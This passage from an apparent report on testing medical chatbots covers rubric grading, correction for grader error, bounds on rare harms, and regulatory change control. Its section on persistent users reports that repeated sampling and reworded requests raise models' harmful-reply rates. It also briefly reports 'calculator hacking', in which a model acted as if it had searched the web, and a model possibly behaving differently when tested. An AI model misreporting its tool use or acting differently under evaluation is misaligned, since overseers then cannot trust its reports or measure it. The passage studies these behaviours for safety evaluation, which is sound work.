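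Most criteria apply to one conversation only, and each carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli and colleagues give two examples: a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. An automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score is then:

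score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points available)

A rubric can distinguish between the replies about chest pain. Suppose it gives 10 points for telling the man to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, and 5 for warning him not to cancel the call, and deducts 8 for recommending somebody else's medicine. A reply that told him only to call an ambulance would get 10 out of 20, or 50%. A reply that met all three positive criteria but also recommended his wife's tablets would get 12, or 60%. The dangerous reply scores higher because the points for its good content more than offset the penalty for the harmful statement. To support a safety claim, testers therefore need to count harmful statements separately.

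Agnoli and colleagues did this for the AI Overviews. On average the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, and omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost. This may be a little unfair to the overviews, which are shorter than the replies HealthBench's physicians had in mind. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. Although 93.4% of the overviews passed a general check for factual errors, 28% of those that passed still made a claim the physicians had warned against.

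### HealthBench Professional and the latest scores

HealthBench is becoming less useful for ranking models. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran eight current models on it and dropped it because their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points on a 100-point scale. It kept a successor, HealthBench Professional, whose questions come from clinicians. The collaboration started with 388 candidate benchmarks, but its final collection includes none designed mainly to test how well models help patients and the public.

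OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides, describes how OpenAI built the newer benchmark. A physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, a second physician reviewed them, and a final adjudication resolved ambiguities. The 190 physicians and OpenAI's researchers reduced 15,079 candidates to 525 tasks. About a third of these tasks came from red teaming, and the selection favoured difficult cases, so a score of 50 does not mean that half of a model's everyday answers are bad. Long replies tend to meet more criteria because they include more content, so the scoring rule deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

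The table below gives results that *InclusionMed* published in November 2026 for the ten models that scored best overall in its comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in each row.

| Kind of task | Lowest of the ten | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 51.3 | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Clinical decision-making | 41.9 | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 21.0 | 48.8 | 62.5 |
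| Medical calculation | 27.6 | 47.0 | 56.3 |

The models do best at patient communication and vary most on safety and ethics, so a buyer who looks only at the average could miss a large difference in the category that matters most to a regulator. When the collaboration grouped the criteria by what they assess, the ten models did worst on gathering information and asking for clarification, with a median pass rate of 66.1%. A model that does not ask the man's age, or how long his chest has been tight, may give a fluent answer that does not fit his case.

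The scoring rule can also affect which model ranks first. Without the length penalty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met more of the completeness criteria than GPT-6 Astra (84.2% against 73.9%, weighted by points) and slightly more of the accuracy criteria (77.4% against 75.6%). Astra leads in every row of the table, where scores include the penalty. The penalty probably explains part of the difference. It is defensible, but a designer who thought patients needed fuller answers could have set it lower and perhaps got a different winner.

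### Panels of clinicians and comparison with a typical clinician

Testers can also ask clinicians to judge the replies directly. Miao and colleagues still regard human evaluation as the gold standard for generative models. They recommend using several clinical reviewers, blinding where possible, and reporting how much the reviewers disagreed.

Clinicians' time limits how many rubrics they can write. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for software that drafts notes from patient visits. They took a median of 18 minutes per case. At that rate, 5,000 conversations would take 1,500 hours. They also found some kinds of clinical reasoning hard to turn into criteria, and one felt that some choices between notes were "a distinction without a difference".

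A panel can compare the chatbot's answers with a clinician's instead of with a perfect answer. The case for this is strong in principle, because patients do not have access to perfect advice. Ophthalmologists, too, missed many cases of the disease that IDx-DR detects. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, a separate panel of physicians rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, above the physician-written replies on every criterion.

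HealthBench Professional includes a similar comparison, which OpenMFM summarises, between physicians and OpenAI's product ChatGPT for Clinicians. The product scored 51.0 to the physicians' 42.7 on questions about diagnosis and treatment, and 64.1 to their 32.1 on writing and documentation. But the underlying model, GPT-5.4, scored only 34.6 on writing when tested without the rest of the product. A hospital that built its own tool on GPT-5.4 therefore could not assume that the tool would do as well on writing as ChatGPT for Clinicians.

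The physicians in these studies were not working under typical clinical conditions. They had more time than a clinic allows, and those in HealthBench Professional had the relevant specialty. But they could not examine anyone, and they had to write chat messages, which is not how most of them treat patients. Even if a chatbot's replies are better than theirs on average, its worst replies may be worse than a doctor's worst. And a doctor's written reply may be the wrong comparison for a user who would otherwise have searched the web or done nothing.

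### The grader is a classifier too

Most large evaluations use automated graders because people cannot read every reply. Agnoli and colleagues, for instance, needed verdicts on 41,180 criteria. A grader that flags replies as harmful or clears them is effectively a narrow classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it clears. Testers can measure both by having clinicians label a sample of the same replies.

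The share of replies that the grader flags therefore differs from the share that are harmful. The flagged share has two parts, harmful replies that the grader catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

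Solving for the true rate gives the correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula for automated graders in the same way. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of a chatbot's replies. The estimated true rate of harmful replies is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%. In 1,000 replies, about 23 would be harmful. The grader would flag about 21 of those and about 29 of the 977 harmless ones, for a total of 50. If the specificity were 95%, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

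*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when the true rate is above it. For the grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, this threshold is 23%. Developers hope for harm rates far below that, so a grader of this quality will usually overstate them.

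### What a published harm rate is worth

A harm rate of 5% from an automated grader means little unless the developer also publishes the grader's specificity and the number of labelled replies used to estimate it. If clinicians label 200 replies as harmless and the grader clears 194 of them, its measured specificity is 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99%. If that grader flags 5% of a model's replies, the true harm rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 4%.

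Agnoli and colleagues, for example, used a classifier called HallOumi to check whether the pages that an overview cites support its statements. It classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. Two people also labelled 100 statements for comparison. HallOumi's labels matched theirs on 51 of the 67 supported statements (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (a specificity of 90.9%). Correcting for these error rates raised the estimate to 56.7%. It also widened the confidence interval from about 2 percentage points to 23 (45.3% to 68.6%), because the interval now reflected the small number of human labels. Their figure of 22.2% for harmful claims comes from GPT-4.1's verdicts without any correction. A rubric may list several harmful claims, and the grader could wrongly flag any of them. With four claims and a specificity of 97% on each, about 11% of harmless overviews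 would get at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

The correction can produce impossible rates when it relies on very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a grader that checked film recommendations against a catalogue, with specificity estimated from three labelled examples. Three of the four corrected rates were negative. The estimate also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

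No formula can correct the results of a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out transactions over several turns. An automated grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and it detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Assessors should therefore have people read some of the replies that the grader cleared, as well as those it flagged.

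These points apply to OpenAI's claim, in its June 2026 announcement, that the share of health responses automated monitors flagged for at least one factuality issue fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not report the share itself or the monitors' sensitivity and specificity. If the monitors' error rates stayed the same, the true improvement would have been greater than 71%, because false alarms would have added about the same amount to the old and new rates. If the newer model's mistakes were more plausible and the monitors missed more of them, the improvement could have been smaller. A 71% fall could also be from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%, and the first would leave far more people with wrong answers.

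### How well graders agree with experts

Defenders of HealthBench's grader usually say that it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Agnoli and colleagues checked this on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples OpenAI released. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a grader finds most of the criteria a reply met and most of those it failed, with few false claims of either. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other.

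This supports using the grader for comparisons, but it supports a harm rate less strongly. The physicians had graded replies only against HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. Those made up about 15% of the criteria in Agnoli and colleagues' study, and the specific warnings about dangerous claims were mostly among the other 85%. The low figure for the physicians is also a problem. If experts often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, a grader can match their average opinion and still be wrong about the disputed cases, and their labels can't be used to detect those errors.

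Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two raters who each flag 10% of replies at random will agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be zero. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which tests advice on hospital patients, an automated grader reached a kappa of 0.42 with the pooled verdict of clinicians. *CLR-voyance* calls this "substantial", although on the scale it cites, that word normally applies to values above 0.6. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that agreement with a panel of six experts rose from 0.431 to 0.787 when the grader answered many small yes-or-no questions instead of judging replies against broad principles.

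That improvement suggests the wording of the criteria matters a great deal. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows the same approach. Each of its criteria describes one expected or prohibited behaviour, and the same medical claim cannot be scored twice within an item.

Graders can be quite accurate on a narrow question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. Even with that accuracy, the Rogan-Gladen formula, which corrects a measured rate for grader error, would reduce a raw rate of 5% to about 2.1%, while hardly changing a raw rate of 20%. Serious harms are usually rare, so measuring how often they occur requires the most accurate graders.

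### Whether a developer's own model can be the grader

OpenAI built both versions of HealthBench, and OpenAI models grade them. *InclusionMed* uses GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional and GPT-6.1 Sol to grade a private set of 312 diagnostic cases, so GPT-6.1 Sol grades some of its own answers. Averaged over these two benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra (58.7) and GPT-6.1 Sol (58.3) score highest, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (55.4). On the three benchmarks where models carry out tasks and scoring relies partly on programmed checks, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 46.1, and GPT-6 Astra scores 36.1.

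This pattern would appear if the grader favoured its own family of models, or if that family reasoned well about cases but was less good at carrying out tasks. OpenAI's physicians rated the difficulty of HealthBench Professional's cases against OpenAI's own models, so selecting hard cases may have biased the scores in the opposite direction, against those models. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

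*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* also used a grader from the same company as one of the four models it tested. The paper defends this choice on the grounds that human labels anchor the grader and that it reports the remaining error. This is a good defence if the labels are independent, but the labelling form showed people the grader's verdict, which the paper admits could have influenced their labels. The choice of people also matters. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* excludes physicians with a direct conflict of interest from the final decision on a disputed criterion. By contrast, four contributors to *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) worked for Canvas Medical, which paid for the clinicians' annotations and whose product supplied the cases. The paper discloses these ties, and they do not make its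 results wrong, but an external assessor would want to reproduce those results.

An outside assessor could test whether a grader favours models from its own developer by having clinicians label replies from several developers' models without knowing which model wrote them. The assessor would then compare the grader's scores with those labels and calculate its sensitivity and specificity separately for each developer. If the rates were the same, using a grader from the same developer as one of the tested models would do little to distort the comparison. If they differed, the assessor could correct each developer's harm rate using the sensitivity and specificity measured on that developer's replies.

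Those figures would not stay valid forever, whoever made the grader. *CLR-voyance* uses its rubrics both to evaluate a model and to reward it during training. A model trained this way learns to avoid what the grader penalises, so its remaining harmful replies will tend to be ones the grader misses. The grader's sensitivity may therefore be lower for the new model than for the old one, and clinicians would have to label a fresh sample before anyone relied on the corrected rate.

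## Why testing before release can miss rare harms

The worst things a chatbot might do, such as recommending a fatal dose or encouraging a suicidal user, may happen in one conversation in a hundred thousand or even less often. A test of a few thousand conversations will usually record none of them, even if the sample is fair and the grader makes no mistakes. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem because missed cases were common enough to count.

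### What a clean test proves

A test with no harmful conversations still limits how common the harm can be. Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

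p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n conversations produces no harmful ones, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true rate of harmful conversations, because at any higher rate more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a harm that affected none of the 819 participants in the IDx-DR analysis, the bound would be about one in 270.

The table applies the rule to a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day.

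| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a clean test of that size can't show this. A single harmful conversation among n raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Testers who found one would need about 4.7 million conversations in total, with no other harmful one, to bring the bound back to one in a million.

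A developer can generate three million conversations fairly easily, but people would need 100,000 hours to judge them at two minutes each. An automated grader with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them, which people could check in 100 hours. But the grader will also miss some harmful replies. If it catches 80% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.8 × n), and the test needs 3.75 million conversations. If it catches 20%, the test needs 15 million.

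### Subgroups and related test items

A bound on the overall rate may not hold for every group of users. For the 3,000 combinations of topic, language and conversation length in the earlier example, a bound of 0.1% in each takes nine million clean conversations in total, and a bound of one in a million takes nine billion. To be 95% confident that all 3,000 bounds hold at once, testers would need to use about 11/n in place of 3/n, which takes nearly four times as many conversations.

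The rule also assumes that each conversation is a fresh, independent trial. Test designers often write one question and produce many variants of it, and a model that answers one variant safely will probably answer the others safely too. A standard approximation for the number of independent items that such a test is worth is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variants per question and r is the correlation between results on variants of the same question. Suppose a test has 3,000 items, made from 100 questions with 30 variants each. If r is 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 194 independent items, and its upper bound is 1.5% instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent items would give. If all variants of a question always pass or fail together, the test is equivalent to 100 independent items and the bound is 3%.

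Testers can do better than the rule of three if they know which kinds of conversation a harm can occur in. Suppose only one conversation in a thousand concerns overdoses, and a harm can happen only in those. If testers sample 3,000 conversations about overdoses and find no instance of the harm, they can bound its rate at 0.1% within that group and at one in a million overall. This is a good argument for stratified sampling, but it assumes the harm can't happen in other conversations, which testers can't check by sampling only conversations about overdoses.

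### The same problem in flight software

Engineers faced this difficulty long before chatbots. In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined it for software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system might need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

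Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. Reliability growth models predict how reliable a program will become from how its failure rate falls as faults are repaired. Butler and Finelli fitted one to experimental data, and it predicted that the program would reach its target reliability after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

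Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine prior beliefs with the test results. If an observer starts with no view about a program's reliability and sees it run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it survives a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer has no other reason to expect safety, a system that passes a test without failing has an even chance of failing within another period as long as the test. For a chatbot that has ten million conversations a day, a test of three million conversations with no harmful ones would leave an even chance of a harmful one within about seven hours of release. An observer with good reasons to expect safety could be more optimistic, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons rather than from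 the test.

A good record with earlier products gives only limited reason for confidence in the next one. If each product is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and all n so far have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success for the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer with five trouble-free releases, this is 6/7, or 86%. They think even this estimate is probably too high, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

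These results apply only partly to chatbots. Butler and Finelli assume that every input has the same probability of causing a failure. For a chatbot, that probability is an average over a particular mixture of uses, and it changes when the mixture does. But their million-year figure comes from a very strict requirement and a system that runs in real time. They acknowledge that a system that receives few inputs can meet such a standard if testers can run it much faster than it runs in use. In their example, a system that gets one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second.

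Chatbot testers are closer to this favourable case, because they can run thousands of conversations at once. A large developer could therefore establish a bound of one in a million, if its graders are good enough. For a harm so severe that society would tolerate it only once in a billion conversations, testers would need three billion conversations without it, equal to 300 days of the chatbot's traffic.

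Adding safeguards may reduce harm less than developers hope, because a safeguard can fail on the same inputs as the model. If a model gives a harmful reply once in a thousand conversations and a filter independently misses one harmful reply in a thousand, the combined rate is one in a million. But if the filter misses half of the harmful replies, perhaps because both the model and the filter misclassify them as harmless, the combined rate is one in 2,000. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder for every version of a program.

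### Estimating a rate and finding a failure

A random sample estimates how often a model fails among the conversations the sample represents. Red teamers instead choose inputs because they expect the model to fail, so if it fails on 40 of their 1,000 attempts, the 4% reflects their skill as much as the model's behaviour. A single failure still proves that the failure is possible, even if a random sample of any size found none. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red teaming finds extreme failures but cannot assign them a probability.

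OpenAI compared two kinds of evidence on its own models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). For the first, the researchers took random conversations between users and an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of replies flagged to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The second kind of evidence came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

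When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. For GPT-5.4, however, the sample's estimates were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The estimate for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 compared with 35.2 after release. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real product.

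The same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates after release, so any harms it fails to recognize would be missing from both, and the two would still agree. The rule of three also limits this method. Williams and colleagues write that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

Several newer methods deliberately search for failures, as red teamers do, but keep track of how much the search has distorted the sample. In one of these, importance sampling, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more readily. They then weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one, so a harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered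 model counts as a thousandth of one. On their benchmarks this needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights, which an outside assessor may not have. The method measures the risk from a given question, so testers still need to know which questions people will ask.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a similar method for inputs. The method gradually learns which inputs are likely to cause errors, samples more of them, and corrects for the oversampling. The researchers used it to estimate error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

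Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. They measure how severe each response is, keep the prompts with the worst responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each of three steps keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent the worst one in a thousand. They tested the method on excessively long and repetitive output, and got estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. Length and repetition come in degrees, so the method can search for progressively worse cases. It might work less well for harms without milder versions, such as when a model gives careful answers until it suddenly recommends a lethal dose. The probabilities also apply to prompts that the method assembles from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in real use.

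### Users who keep trying

An average rate of harm across all users can hide what a determined user could achieve. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, 100 of them with people seeking help with a serious crime, and it helps all of them. The safeguards failed in all 100 conversations, but the overall rate of this harm is only one in 100,000.

Such a person can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is one in a thousand, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

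Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by giving 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness in its word choice, 74% produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

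Changing the wording can help an attacker even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests, each in 25 ordinary ways. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries, but would give one to a reworded version 19% of the time. An attacker would notice which wording worked and build on it, so attempts are not independent and the formula may understate the chance of success.

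### Forecasting from smaller tests

If testers can't run enough conversations to see a rare failure, they might predict it from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal when testers try them once, even though one would produce the behaviour once in fifty attempts and the other once in a billion. Testers who only count failures would miss the warning from the first query.

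The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n:

Q(n) ≈ c + d × ln(n)

Testers find the constants c and d by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They can extend the line from, say, 1,000 queries to 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability for the most dangerous query they should expect at that scale. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

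To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with the rest. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error for these forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some must have been wrong by far more. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

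Most of these checks measured the chance that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any replies. This measure leaves out every other way the model could give the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. They forecast whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were right. They also forecast how often 100,000 sets of developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst set of instructions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

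The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is least likely to be true when attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it only on query sets up to a thousand times as large as the original test. They believe it would extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but a line fitted to ten points can become inaccurate when extended that far.

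Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful reply, instead of relying on a single sentence. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and found that the forecasts matched well. This supports using better elicitation probabilities but hardly tests the extrapolation, because the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first and rewordings of the same request will have ended up in both. Neither study compared a forecast with what happened in a deployment of millions of conversations.

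### Showing that the model lacks the ability

Defenders of testing before release can reply that testers don't need to count the gravest harms if they can show that a model is unable to help cause them. A model that lacks the information needed to make a nerve agent cannot explain how to make one, however often or cleverly people ask. Testers who can establish such an inability need neither a representative sample of users nor an estimate of how many are malicious. A proven inability is also a much stronger basis for a safety claim than a sample of responses in which no harm appeared. Capability tests look for such inabilities by measuring what a model can do under favourable conditions.

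It is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or testers may not have found the instructions, tools or additional training it needs to succeed. Jones and colleagues point out that even an automated search for a behaviour can miss it by searching in the wrong place. Failure is stronger evidence that the ability is absent if testers remove the safeguards, use expert help and try harder than any plausible attacker would. The result still applies only to that model with those tools, and a later version may need a new test. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to show instead that the safeguards work, including against persistent users.

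Many serious harms don't require rare expertise. Any chatbot fluent enough to discuss symptoms can tell a man with chest pain to wait until later in the week to see a doctor, and any chatbot that can sympathise with a despairing user can also agree that life is not worth living. Testers can't rule out these harms by showing that a model lacks some ability, so they have to estimate how often the harms happen, and the rarest may be found only through monitoring after release.

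## Whether test results hold in use

A safety claim also requires that people use the product the testers examined, and that they use it in much the same way. IDx-DR met both conditions fairly well because its software was locked and its label restricted its use. A chatbot's maker can change it overnight, and the public uses it without training. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

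### Different answers to the same question

A language model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible continuation is, and most products then choose among the more likely ones partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, even if nobody has changed the product.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a medicine correctly 99% of the time. If ten people ask it independently, the chance that all ten get a correct answer is 0.99^10, or about 90%. For 100 people it is about 37%.

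Despite this variation, testers can still get a fair estimate of the average error rate by drawing questions at random and asking each one once. But they can't tell from one answer per question whether every question occasionally gets a wrong answer or a few questions always do. For example, two chatbots could each have an error rate of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of error on every question, while the second is always wrong on 1% of questions and always right on the rest. The table shows what testers could expect to find with 1,000 questions.

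| | 1% chance of error on every question | Always wrong on 1% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when each question is asked once | about 10 | about 10 |
| Errors when each question is asked ten times | about 100 | about 100 |
| Questions with at least one error in ten runs | about 96 | about 10 |

If a user of the first chatbot asks again, they will probably get the right answer and may notice that the two replies disagree. A user of the second will get the same wrong answer every time. The second chatbot's errors recur, though, so its maker can find and fix them more easily.

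Developers can make a model's answers more repeatable by reducing randomness, but the repeated answer may be wrong. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a commercial model on symptom descriptions in Japanese from invented patients. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Removing almost all the randomness made its answers more reproducible, but it still recommended actions that were not urgent enough for cases with warning signs. Testers therefore need to report consistency and accuracy separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) set out to do this for three models answering questions about breathing problems.

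### Changes to the product

Repeated runs can measure random variation, but they can't show how the product will behave after its maker changes it. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an article by the health care law firm Hall Render, lists parts that may change after release, including the underlying model, its standing instructions, the way it retrieves documents, the safeguards and the user interface. Changing any one of these can alter the product's answers.

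Even a controlled trial may not keep the product fixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that gave one group of novices the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and another group only the internet. The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the first group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. The researchers also had the models' safety classifiers switched off, which is sensible for finding out what models can help people do, but the public uses these models with safeguards.

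Testing every new version thoroughly takes a lot of work. Suppose the old version gives a seriously wrong answer in 1% of conversations, and testers want to know whether an update has raised this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 7,700 independent conversations with each version. They may need fewer if they give both versions the same questions and compare the answers in pairs. A company that rewrites its chatbot's instructions every week would have to repeat these tests every week.

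### Predetermined change control plans

In a predetermined change control plan, a medical device manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and why the device will remain safe and effective. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

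These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can specify. Suppose the maker of a retinal classifier wants it to work with a second camera. The maker can promise to photograph 300 patients with both cameras and to release the change only if the results agree at a stated rate. The FDA can judge this plan in advance because it knows what will change and has good reason to expect everything else to stay the same.

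Suppose a company sells a device that advises people on blood thinners by sending each question to a general-purpose model on another company's servers. If the supplier replaces that model with a newer one, customers will be using a different product from the one the device company tested, even though the company has changed none of its own code, instructions or labelling. Its plan for predefined changes could hardly have described the new model, which may not have existed when the FDA approved the plan. Hall Render points out this tension between such plans and systems whose changes are hard to specify in advance.

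The company could instead write a plan that specifies the test rather than the change, so that any new model would be acceptable if the device passed the same assessment as before. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers something similar, using the assessment before sale as a baseline for judging later modifications. Such a plan should work for errors that are common enough to count and that the assessment covers. It gives less protection against other errors, because a new language model may differ from the old one in ways that nobody thought to test. The engineers who add a camera to a retinal classifier have much better reason to assume that its other behaviour will stay the same.

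A device company can reduce the problem by paying for access to a fixed version of the model, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that OpenAI says it has phased out the ChatGPT model used in a February 2026 study of medical advice. The company can also require the supplier to announce changes. Covington notes that the FDA has asked which contractual and technical measures would let manufacturers detect and respond to a supplier's updates. One technical measure would be to send the model a fixed set of questions every day. Because the answers vary at random, the company would have to ask each question many times and look for a change in how often each answer appears.

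In her article on the discussion paper, Lenz explains that the existing quality rules require manufacturers to verify a device again after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift without one. This could happen if users start asking different questions, or if the device retrieves web pages and those pages change. Only repeat testing after release would reveal this drift.

The FDA has little experience with generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no device now on the market uses it in a regulated way.

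### Confidential files on the underlying model

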